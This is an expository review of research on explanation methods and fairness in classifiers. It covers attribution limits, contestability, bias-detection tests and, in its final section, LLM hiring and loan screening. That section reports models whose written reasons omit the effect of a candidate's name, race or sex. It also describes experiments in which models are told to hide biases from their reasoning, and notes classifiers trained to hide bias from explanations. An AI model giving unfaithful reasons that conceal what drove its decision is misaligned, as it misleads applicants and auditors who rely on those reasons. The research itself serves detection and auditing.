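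The proofs compare a simple rule with known values, but a real bank has to estimate those values from limited data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simpler models often predict new cases better because they avoid fitting noise. On the Florida rearrest data, random forests were not significantly more accurate than short rule lists, so a more complex rule may gain little.

If a bank never records payment histories, even an opaque, highly complex classifier must pool people who differ only in those histories. An additive model that uses every recorded feature, however, is not a simple rule by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition. Their result is therefore a better argument against leaving out informative features than against readable classifiers in general. They also say that simple rules may be easier to audit, a benefit their two measures do not capture.

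### What an attribution reveals about nearby cases

A refused applicant who sees a SHAP value for income may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can fail to do better than random guessing at answering such questions.

The proof covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Second, if a classifier's score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

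Take two classifiers that use only income and approve anyone who scores at least 50. The comparison data contain one person at each income.

| Income | Score from classifier P | Score from classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 30,000 | 40 | 50 |
| 40,000 | 45 | 45 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 35 | 35 |

An applicant who earns 40,000 scores 45 with either classifier, which is 10 points above the average, so her SHAP value for income is +10 with both. Earning another 10,000 would get her the loan if the bank uses P, but would lower her score if it uses Q, under which she would have got the loan with an income of 30,000.

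The general proof relies on the fact that an attribution depends on an average that includes people far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues pick any pattern of scores near her and any attribution, then adjust the scores of people far from her until the average produces that attribution. Any attribution is therefore compatible with any nearby pattern, so nobody can infer one from the other.

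The theorem requires a classifier flexible enough for such adjustments. Neural networks usually are, but linear classifiers are not, and attributions describe linear classifiers correctly. The feature must also have more than a few possible values, so the theorem covers age and income but not a yes-or-no feature such as sex.

"No better than guessing" describes the worst case. A test based on attributions has to work for every classifier of the given type, and for some of them it raises false alarms at least as often as it makes correct detections. Attributions can also do poorly on average. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for one simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

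They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because they use only cases near the applicant, but no method did well on images.

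These results imply that an attribution near zero does not prove that a feature has no effect, though attributions are commonly read that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on survival. For the same reason, a lender could not prove that its classifier ignores age by pointing to a near-zero value for age.

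The best response to these limits is to test the classifier directly by changing the feature and running it again. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5 percent can move the score by at least 1 percent. If there is a known limit on how fast the score can change, five runs have a 92 percent chance of detecting this, according to the formula in Bilodeau and colleagues. For ten features at once, the number of runs rises to about 20,000. An auditor with access to the classifier can often run it that many times, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank can't run it at all.

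### Whether an audit can certify fair explanations

The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that no post-hoc method that uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs can certify explanations as fair. The survey defines explanations as fair if people who match on all task-relevant features get the same range of explanations, whatever their group.

A developer who knows which cases an auditor's explanation method will submit could build a classifier that treats real applicants unfairly but classifies those cases exactly as a fair classifier would. The explanations would then look the same as those of the fair classifier. This could happen with LIME, for example, because it submits altered copies of applicants' records, which may not look like real ones.

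The argument shows that explanations can look fair when the classifier's decisions are unfair. This is less than the survey claims. The survey's definition concerns only explanations, so two classifiers that produce the same explanation for every person must both satisfy it or both violate it.

Even that depends on the auditor's cases differing from the real ones. Susan's college uses five yes-or-no features, so there are only 32 possible applicants and an auditor could submit them all. A lender's classifier usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all. An audit that finds no discrimination then can't rule it out, although finding two otherwise identical people treated differently still proves it.

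The survey also argues that nobody can establish the fairness of explanations from observed data without causal assumptions, because each real person belongs to only one group. But an auditor who can run the classifier can test whether it uses the ethnicity field by changing only that field, which requires no causal assumptions. The auditor does need them to work out what someone's income and postcode would have been had they belonged to another group.

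They also matter when an auditor chooses which features are relevant, because the survey's definition excludes proxies from the matching. The three-rule bank passes if the auditor counts postcode as relevant, since applicants who match then always get the same explanation. It fails if the auditor counts postcode as a proxy, because 18 people in group B get the explanation "listed postcode" and nobody in group A with a similar income and payment record does. The auditor can't tell from the data alone which choice is right, so the survey's conclusion holds here for a narrower reason than the one it gives.

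### Errors near the applicant

An applicant who is refused a loan may want the bank to reverse its decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a bank to do this by its own standards. In their account, the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying, given their features, is above a threshold.

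They distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest:

- Normative contestability: the bank misjudged the person, for example by refusing someone who would have repaid.
- Epistemic contestability: the decision is wrong by the bank's threshold, given the true chance of repaying for people with her features.
- Somewhere contestability: the bank would make a wrong decision about someone with similar features.
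- Somewhere inaccuracy: the classifier misestimates the chance for someone with similar features, though every decision may still be right.

Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors reach only the lower two, even when the applicant combines them with a sound rule of thumb.

Their example of a counterfactual comes from German credit data. A classifier refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. If such similar applications deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But it could be the approval, in which case the refusal was right. (The example is an extreme one. Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual, and the classifier was an overgrown decision tree with 68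 percent accuracy, in data where 70 percent of people are good risks.)

LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight for the same applicant, as if asking for more money made her a better risk. If LIME's linear model fits closely enough, this conflict with common sense proves that some of the classifier's estimates for her or similar applicants are wrong, but not that any of its decisions are. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that estimates 0.8 when the true chance is 0.6 still makes the right decision.

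An anchor can conflict with a rule of thumb about what should be enough for a loan, such as good savings. The conflict shows that the classifier is wrong about some people who fit both the anchor and the rule, but the applicant may not be one of them. If she does have good savings and the rule is sound, then the refusal is wrong, but the rule is enough to show this without the anchor.

### Evidence that can justify a reversal

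Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can reach the top two levels. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. Either the 40 or the 60 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

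This assumes that her recorded features are correct and that the bank has no reason to prefer the model it used. The guaranteed chance of error equals the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 50 percent. That chance seems a good reason to review a decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it. Agreement among all 100 models doesn't prove the decision right either, since they may share a mistake.

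Incorrect data can give an applicant more conclusive evidence against a refusal. If the three-rule bank recorded three late payments for someone who made only one, she can prove the error and ask the bank to run the classifier again. If the classifier then approves her, the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own classifier. To use such evidence, people need to see the data held about them and be able to try corrected values.

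An applicant can also offer facts that the classifier never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history. They prove that extra features never increase the average error of the best possible classifier. But a bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters. Some mistakes can't be shown with any evidence available at the time. For example, a bank might refuse a poor applicant who later wins the lottery and could have repaid the loan.

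Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, and none of this evidence is designed to expose it. If people in the listed districts default more often, refusing an applicant because of her postcode may be correct by the bank's threshold but still be indirect discrimination. Similarly, if a classifier uses ethnicity itself because it helps predict defaults, its decisions may be correct by that threshold but still discriminatory.

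### How counterfactuals help people complain

An applicant can complain of discrimination without showing that the bank misjudged her chance of repaying a loan. Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual can be enough to challenge a decision if it shows that a rejected job candidate would have got an interview had she been white, because the decision then depended on her race, and it should not have.

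Huang and Grote also set a lower standard of proof. They ask only for evidence strong enough to start a review, which may not be strong enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German applicant whom the classifier refused for asking for too little has an excellent case for a review. The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues concern overturning decisions, so the two positions conflict much less than they appear to.

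Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. Employers screened applicants with a personality test, and his case became the subject of a discrimination lawsuit. He needed to know the counterfactual, that he would have got an interview with a better test score, since otherwise he could hardly blame the test. But he also needed to show that his illness had lowered his score and did not affect his work. Reports from his previous jobs helped with the last point. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

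The applicant also has to receive the right counterfactual. The program might report an extra year of experience as the smallest change that would have got him hired, even though he would also have been hired if he were white. An employer has little reason to volunteer the second counterfactual. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on any true counterfactual about a forbidden feature, however large the change is by the program's measure.

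Forbidden features may also matter only in combination, as sex and hometown did in Bob's college admission. Five yes-or-no features that the employer must not use can change in 31 combinations. Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, would let people try a limited number of changes themselves, though they expect companies to object that this exposes trade secrets. An applicant allowed ten tries would have to guess which of the 31 combinations to test.

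## Tests of explanations on classifiers known to be unfair

An explanation method with no guarantee may still work well in practice. To test this, researchers measure how a classifier treats each group and check whether explanations of its decisions agree with the measurement.

Early tests were less demanding. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) tried four explanation tools on about 6,200 COMPAS records and noted which functions each tool had, but did not measure how well the tools worked. All four could list the most influential features, but none let users mark a feature as protected and examine its effect. The paper warned that readers could easily miss proxies for protected features.

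### Finding biased predictions in hate speech detection

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on five language models that labelled online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa for the task, and just asked the other three models whether a comment was hate speech. The comments came from two public collections, and each mentioned a race, sex or religion without using a slur.

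Unfair treatment is easy to measure in text because a researcher can swap the identity word and run the classifier again. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 0.60 when it is about Christians and 0.70 when it is about Jews. The average of the other two is 0.65, so the unfairness of the original prediction is 0.15.

The explanation methods score each word by its contribution to the prediction. Wang and colleagues measured the classifier's reliance on identity as the largest absolute score of any identity word. They then checked whether predictions with high reliance were also the unfair ones.

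With the best explanation methods, the predictions that relied most on words naming a group, such as a race, were usually the unfair ones. One of these methods, occlusion, deletes a word and records how much the score changes. Several methods that measure how sensitive the score is to each word also did well, but only when Wang and colleagues used the size of the effect and ignored its direction. On 4,000 predictions about comments mentioning race, they flagged the half with the highest reliance on such words. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest, so the flagged half contained about 98 percent of the total unfairness. Asking a language model to pick out the biased predictions worked much worse.

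The flag is more useful for narrowing a search than for judging a single case, since its correlation with the amount of unfairness was only 0.19. It also saves an auditor little work, because the reliance score requires a list of identity words, and anyone with that list and access to the classifier can measure unfairness directly by swapping the words. Wang and colleagues also found that a method's faithfulness did not determine how well it detected bias, so a developer can't choose a bias detector by its faithfulness.

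### Choosing and training a fairer classifier

Wang and colleagues tested two ways to find the fairest of seven versions of BERT, one ordinary and six trained with various techniques for reducing bias. They ranked the versions by their average reliance on identity words in a sample of 200 to 500 comments, and again by swapping those words in the same sample. They then compared both rankings with the unfairness of each version on new comments.

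Swapping the words worked better than using explanations. For the models that were only prompted, it put the versions in exactly the right order, and no explanation method consistently did as well. The explanations also often took more computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased changes how its attributions behave, so a version with a lower number than another may not be fairer.

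Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gap in error rates between groups. These gaps can be large even when swapping words has little effect on predictions. Changing the race mentioned in a comment moved ordinary BERT's predicted probability by only 3.2 points on average, but BERT missed toxic comments about one racial group 10 points more often than those about the other.

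Explanations were more useful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + α × average reliance on identity words,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This consistently narrowed the gap in missed toxic comments for race, sex and religion, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Older techniques often improved one measure at the expense of another. For example, adding copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped cut BERT's average unfairness on race from 3.2 points to 0.5, but widened the gap in missed toxic comments from 10 points to 18.

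Wang and colleagues chose α separately for each fairness measure, so the improvements on different measures may come from different trained models. Dimanov and colleagues had found in 2020 that a similar penalty could make a classifier both less accurate and less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to choosing α for fairness as well as accuracy.

Training a classifier to have low attributions on identity words might only teach it to hide its bias from explanations. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the detection test on the retrained models. Explanations based on attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words, became much worse at finding bias, especially if the training penalty had also used attention. Occlusion still worked. An auditor should therefore use a different method from the one the developer trained against.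 (An operator can also deliberately supply explanations that make an unfair classifier look fair.)

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation method can also be faithful on average but describe the classifier badly for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on four datasets. For each, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, treated both as black boxes, and explained them with LIME, SHAP, an additive model and a small decision tree. They measured faithfulness by how often the simple model behind an explanation matched the black box's prediction.

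The table shows the average difference between groups in how often LIME's simple model agreed with the classifier, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

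For the bar exam network, LIME agreed with the classifier 21 points less often for the racial group with the worst explanations than on average. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its values add up exactly to the score. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features, as a bank would have to do if it listed only the main reasons in a letter.

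These gaps can mislead anyone who judges a classifier's fairness from an imitation of it. Suppose a black box approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B. A small decision tree imitating it makes the same decision for 95.5 percent of the applicants, all but nine. Of those nine, the tree refuses one in group A and approves eight in group B, so it approves 59 and 50 applicants in total. Its ratio of selection rates is therefore 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, while the black box's ratio is 0.70.

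Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, for two groups, the difference between the two models' gaps in selection rates always equals the difference between the imitation's average errors in each group. In the example, the tree's approval rate is 1 point too low in group A and 8 points too high in group B, which accounts for the whole drop in the gap from 18 points to 9.

The differences in agreement seem to arise partly because the features carry information about the group. When Balagopalan and colleagues used only ten intensive-care features that revealed almost nothing about sex, the differences fell to 0.6 points or less. It also helped to make the black box fairer with adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict each person's group from the classifier's predictions and trains the classifier to make this harder. For the bar exam, this cut the decision tree's gap from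 7.4 points to 0.8. But the debiased network predicted that over 99 percent of students would pass, and a classifier that gives nearly everyone the same prediction is easy to imitate.

Changing the explanation method had mixed results. Training LIME's simple model a second time, with extra weight on the cases it first got wrong, reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on the rearrest data. Training the decision tree on equal numbers from each group did not help consistently. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated law school admissions, without real admissions officers, and found that less faithful explanations led to worse decisions about disadvantaged groups.

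Later researchers have tried to make the explanations themselves equal. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a goal called equalized explainability, under which each group should receive the same distribution of feature attributions. This goal can conflict with equal faithfulness. The hypothetical bank with three rules refuses people because of their postcode only in group B, so faithful explanations have to differ between the groups. Making them identical without changing the bank's rules would hide the discrimination.

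### Fairness training that moves the bias elsewhere

Explanations can also show whether an attempt to remove bias has only moved it to another feature. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give the example of loan officers who set interest rates by salary and race:

rate = base − salary − race.

Suppose race is +1 for white applicants and −1 for others, so a non-white applicant pays 2 points more than a white applicant with the same salary. The lender now trains a model on these past decisions but leaves out race. The data include the applicant's neighbourhood, coded +1 if it is wealthy and −1 if it is poor, which has a correlation of 0.6 with race but none with salary. If half the applicants are white and half the neighbourhoods are wealthy, the model learns

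rate = base − salary − 0.6 × neighbourhood.

People in poor neighbourhoods now pay 1.2 points more, although the loan officers never considered where anyone lived. If salary is unrelated to race, the average gap between white and non-white applicants is still 0.72 points, down from 2. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes the same problem with sex, where repayment patterns reveal enough about gender that bias remains after the lender deletes the gender field.

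Grabowicz and colleagues instead train the model with race included. To set someone's rate, they calculate what it would be if that person were of each race, then average the results, weighted by each race's share of the population. In the example, everyone with the same salary then pays the same rate, whatever their neighbourhood.

To compare averaging over race with other methods, the researchers generated artificial data in which they knew how much each feature should matter, and raised the correlation between the protected feature and another feature from 0 to 1. In one version, the other feature had no effect on the true outcome, so any influence it had on a trained model must have come from the training. They measured influence with SHAP and a method of their own. Established methods for fair training, such as reweighing the data and limiting the gap between groups, could shift influence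 onto features associated with the protected one or reverse the discrimination. Averaging over race prevented direct discrimination, reduced the gap in outcomes and kept accuracy relatively high.

This approach preserves the influence all the other features had on past decisions. If loan officers used to charge more in poor neighbourhoods because of who lived there, the new model will do so too. Grabowicz and colleagues say that if salaries already reflect discrimination by employers, the bank needs to correct the salaries first. Someone therefore has to decide which of the old influences were fair.

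### Finding and explaining clusters of discrimination

Automatic tests can find thousands of cases in which changing only protected features changes a prediction, too many for an auditor to read. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) present HyFair, a program that looks for the worst cases and describes what they have in common. They tested it on 20 small neural networks, 12 that predict income from census data and 8 that predict whether a bank's customers will subscribe to a service.

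HyFair works in three steps:

1. It writes two copies of the network as a set of equations and inequalities, gives both the same unprotected features, and searches for the protected features that make their scores differ most. If the largest possible difference is 0.05 or less, the network passes.
2. Otherwise, it searches near the cases it has found for people whose scores vary most with their protected features. It groups scores into bands about 0.05 wide and counts the bands each person could fall into.
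3. It makes 5,000 altered copies of the worst cases and trains a decision tree to separate the most extreme 5 percent from the rest. It keeps a branch of the tree only if people who don't meet the branch's conditions have clearly fewer possible scores.

On one income network, changing only the protected features of some people could move them among 19 score bands, giving them almost any score. Only about 4 of the 2,245 discriminatory cases were this extreme. The tree's rules placed them among unmarried people who worked between 39 and 64 hours a week, had capital gains of no more than 11,000 and met several other conditions. Akash and colleagues then retrained the network using these rules and cases, and the number of discriminatory cases fell to about 770.

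HyFair's explanations covered a larger range of cases than LIME's on every network and held up better on more than 78 percent of them. However, LIME was not designed for this task, so Akash and colleagues had to combine its explanations for many individual people. Breaking the conditions in HyFair's explanations reduced the discrimination, which is better evidence for HyFair because it directly tests whether those conditions matter.

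HyFair's certificates of fairness are less convincing. HyFair found no violations in two of the bank networks, and Akash and colleagues treated both as certified, but an older program, Fairify, found violations in each. Either one program is wrong or the two were not testing quite the same thing. HyFair also searches all possible inputs, which may include people who cannot exist, so it could raise false alarms like the one about the employee who was neither male nor female.

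### Whether a readable credit model is fairer

A readable classifier is not necessarily a fair one. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared classifiers on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. The readable classifier, a logistic regression with no sensitive features, had a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized group defined by ethnicity and social position, well below the four-fifths threshold. Among people who would have repaid, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for that group.

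A neural network was more accurate than the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its ratio of selection rates was even lower, at 0.58. By this measure, the logistic regression was fairer than the network but still unfair. The comparison involves only one lender, and the ratio also depends on how many applicants a classifier approves.

Correcting for bias in training made more difference than the choice of classifier. Reweighing gives each training case the weight

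(share of cases expected if group and repayment were unrelated) ÷ (actual share).

Suppose half of all borrowers belong to group B, and 85 percent of all borrowers repay but only 80 percent of those in group B do. If group and repayment were unrelated, group B borrowers who repaid would make up 42.5 percent of the data. They actually make up 40 percent, so each gets a weight of 1.06. Group B borrowers who defaulted make up 10 percent instead of the expected 7.5 percent, so each gets a weight of 0.75. In the weighted data, both groups repay at the same rate.

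Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011. Alcarva's abstract gives this result without naming the classifier, so it can't be attributed to the readable model. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, higher than that of the uncorrected logistic regression, so the debiased model was almost certainly one of the opaque ones. In that case, a lender that chose the readable model and did nothing else would have had a less fair and less accurate classifier than the debiased one.

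### What benchmark data leave out

Explanation methods are much easier to score when researchers have built the bias into the classifier themselves. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025) tested a method that looks for bias by comparing a person with groups of similar people. The method made no mistakes on classifiers with known biases. On models trained on real bank marketing and rearrest data, nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers could only count the biases each method reported. Where the new method reported a bias that an older one did not, it may have been more sensitive or raised a false alarm.

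Artificial bias also tends to be simple. In the loan example from Grabowicz and colleagues, only one feature is linked to race, while a real lender's data may contain dozens of weak proxies that matter only in combination. The hate speech tests used comments that explicitly name a group, so they cannot show whether explanations would reveal bias against people whose dialect or choice of topics suggests their race. In those cases, there is no single identity word to check or swap.

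Researchers also reuse the same few datasets. The 1994 census data appear in the tests of fair rule lists, unequal faithfulness and HyFair, and the Florida rearrest data are almost as common. Several methods succeeding on the same census table is weaker evidence than success on several lenders' own records would be. The size of an effect can also vary greatly between datasets. For example, LIME's gap was 20.6 points on income but only 1.4 on deaths in intensive care.

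All these researchers could run the classifier as often as they liked, and they knew each person's group or could change it. None of them tested what a refused applicant could learn from the one explanation she receives.

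## Reasons that language models give for their own classifications

Some classifiers can explain their decisions in ordinary sentences. Recruitment platforms increasingly screen résumés with large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue a text. The employer writes a prompt containing instructions, a job description and a résumé, and asks whether to interview the candidate. The model's "yes" or "no" is the classification, and the model also writes reasons if the employer asks for them.

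Many prompts ask a language model for its reasoning before its answer, a format called chain of thought. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. When the model screens a résumé, its answer therefore depends partly on the reasoning and partly on the résumé, including the candidate's name. The name could affect the answer directly, or affect which facts the reasoning presents as strengths, without ever appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning can then look like the logical steps behind the decision even though it omits the name's influence.

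### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

A reason is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it is what influenced the decision. In the standard test, researchers change only a name or another sign of a protected feature in a case, then compare both the decisions and the stated reasons.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time, so age and skills alone did not determine its preference. Its explanations usually cited skills, traits or age, but never sex.

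In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. Incomplete explanations are the bigger concern for a reader looking for discrimination, because the omitted influence may be a protected feature.

In a 2023 paper, Turpin and colleagues gave models ambiguous questions about pairs of people, written to elicit social stereotypes, and added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying. As Matton and colleagues describe the result, models could cite this evidence to justify an answer that a stereotype had influenced, without mentioning the stereotype.

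Matton and colleagues ran a broader test on 30 of these questions. For each fact in a question, they measured how much changing it affected the answers and how often the explanations mentioned it. The explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently mentioned people's behaviour and left out their social identity, regardless of how much each had affected the answer.

In one question, Matton and colleagues asked two models which of two volunteers was incompetent, a rich man checking the oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. Both models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and gave the ambiguity as their reason. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was still ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the models' safety training, so a model can misstate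 its reason even when its answer is cautious.

### Hiring decisions that changed with the name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the test on real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and used four different wordings to tell the models not to discriminate.

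With short, simple prompts, the models selected each group for interviews at almost the same rate. Gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Meta's name, the job's locations and text about the company's culture from its careers page. All three then selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed this gap, but it came back when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants.

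The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over the four wordings, and up to 15 points for some combinations of model, prompt and wording. They always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. Many people would expect the opposite, but rejecting a man because of his sex is also direct discrimination.

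Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, but the written reasoning never mentioned race or sex in these cases.

In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. Both explanations cited 20 years of experience, an engineering degree, a mostly military career and an unpolished résumé. Williams's explanation was that her skills were transferable and she was worth interviewing despite the format. Baker's was that the format and the military background might keep him out of the top tier. Each explanation would seem reasonable to someone who had not read the other.

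The reasons the model gave for accepting Williams are not a sufficient reason in the logical sense, because Baker had the same experience and degree and was turned down. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some of the 63 reversals may have been due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points.

### Editing the model's internal representations

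Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias without relying on anything the models wrote. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of the text it processes. Karvonen and Marks ran the models on artificial texts that differed in the race of the person described, and averaged the activations for each race. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that represents race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

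While the model reads a résumé, the program then replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose the average position is 6 for white people and 2 for Black people, so b is 4. An activation at 5.5 and another at 2.5 both move to 4, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.

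The editing reduced the gaps between groups in all four models that Karvonen and Marks tried, typically to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. Before editing, Mistral Small had favoured Black candidates by 11 points in the realistic setting. The editing also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black or a mostly white university, even though the direction had been found from other texts. The models had favoured candidates from the historically Black universities, so the university was acting as a proxy for race.

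The editing lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it also raised one model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but a rise this large means the model became more lenient towards both groups. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer can't use it on a closed model rented over the internet. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women.

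### Searching for factors that nobody listed

A name-swap test finds only the bias that someone thought to test for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests facts that might sway a decision.
2. For each fact, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the fact and one that removes it.
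3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons. The program counts how many decisions change in each direction.
4. The program drops a fact if the reasons cite it in more than 30 percent of the changed decisions. It reports the others if the imbalance between the two directions is too large to be chance.

Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women without saying so, and five favoured names or affiliations associated with Black people, usually by 3 to 5 points. The program also found the factors in the table below. Earlier researchers had already identified religious bias by hand, but not the other three:

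| Task | Model | What the model favoured | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaking Spanish | 4.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Good English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | A minority religion | 3.7 |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The model's reasons mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of all the decisions that changed with religion.

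To check the program, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply certain biases and hide them from its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It can still miss any factor that the first model doesn't suggest. A factor left out of a model's reasoning also isn't necessarily improper. A lender might be able to defend a preference for good English, although it could also be a proxy for ethnicity.

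Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations were much more open than those of the other models. They mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted a demographic fact and called it irrelevant. The program counts such a denial as a mention and may drop the factor, even if it did affect the decision. An explanation that mentions race may therefore still be unfaithful.

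### The case for stated reasons

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that stated reasons are still useful because they help people predict what a model will do. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to classify cases such as patients and employees. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first one. The score is

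(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent corrects 6 of every 20 errors, which gives a score of 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that its own explanations contain some information about how the model decides.

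Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor who read them was wrong about what the model would decide in a second case. In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. But they found no sign that explanations generally hide social bias. When models predicted income, their explanations were no more likely to mislead if the second person differed in race, sex or age than if those features stayed the same.

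This result is compatible with the hiring experiments, because people can predict most decisions from an explanation that hides discrimination. Suppose an applicant's sex changes 4 decisions in 100 and the reasons never mention sex. Someone who relies on the reasons will still predict the other 96 correctly. A bias of that size barely lowers an overall accuracy score, though it could affect thousands of applicants.

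Training can make models' explanations more likely to mention what influenced their answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer, to exam-style questions. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the answer would have been without the hint. After this training, scores for detecting answers that a hint had changed rose by 35 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the models about the test or having them reason for longer worked less well.

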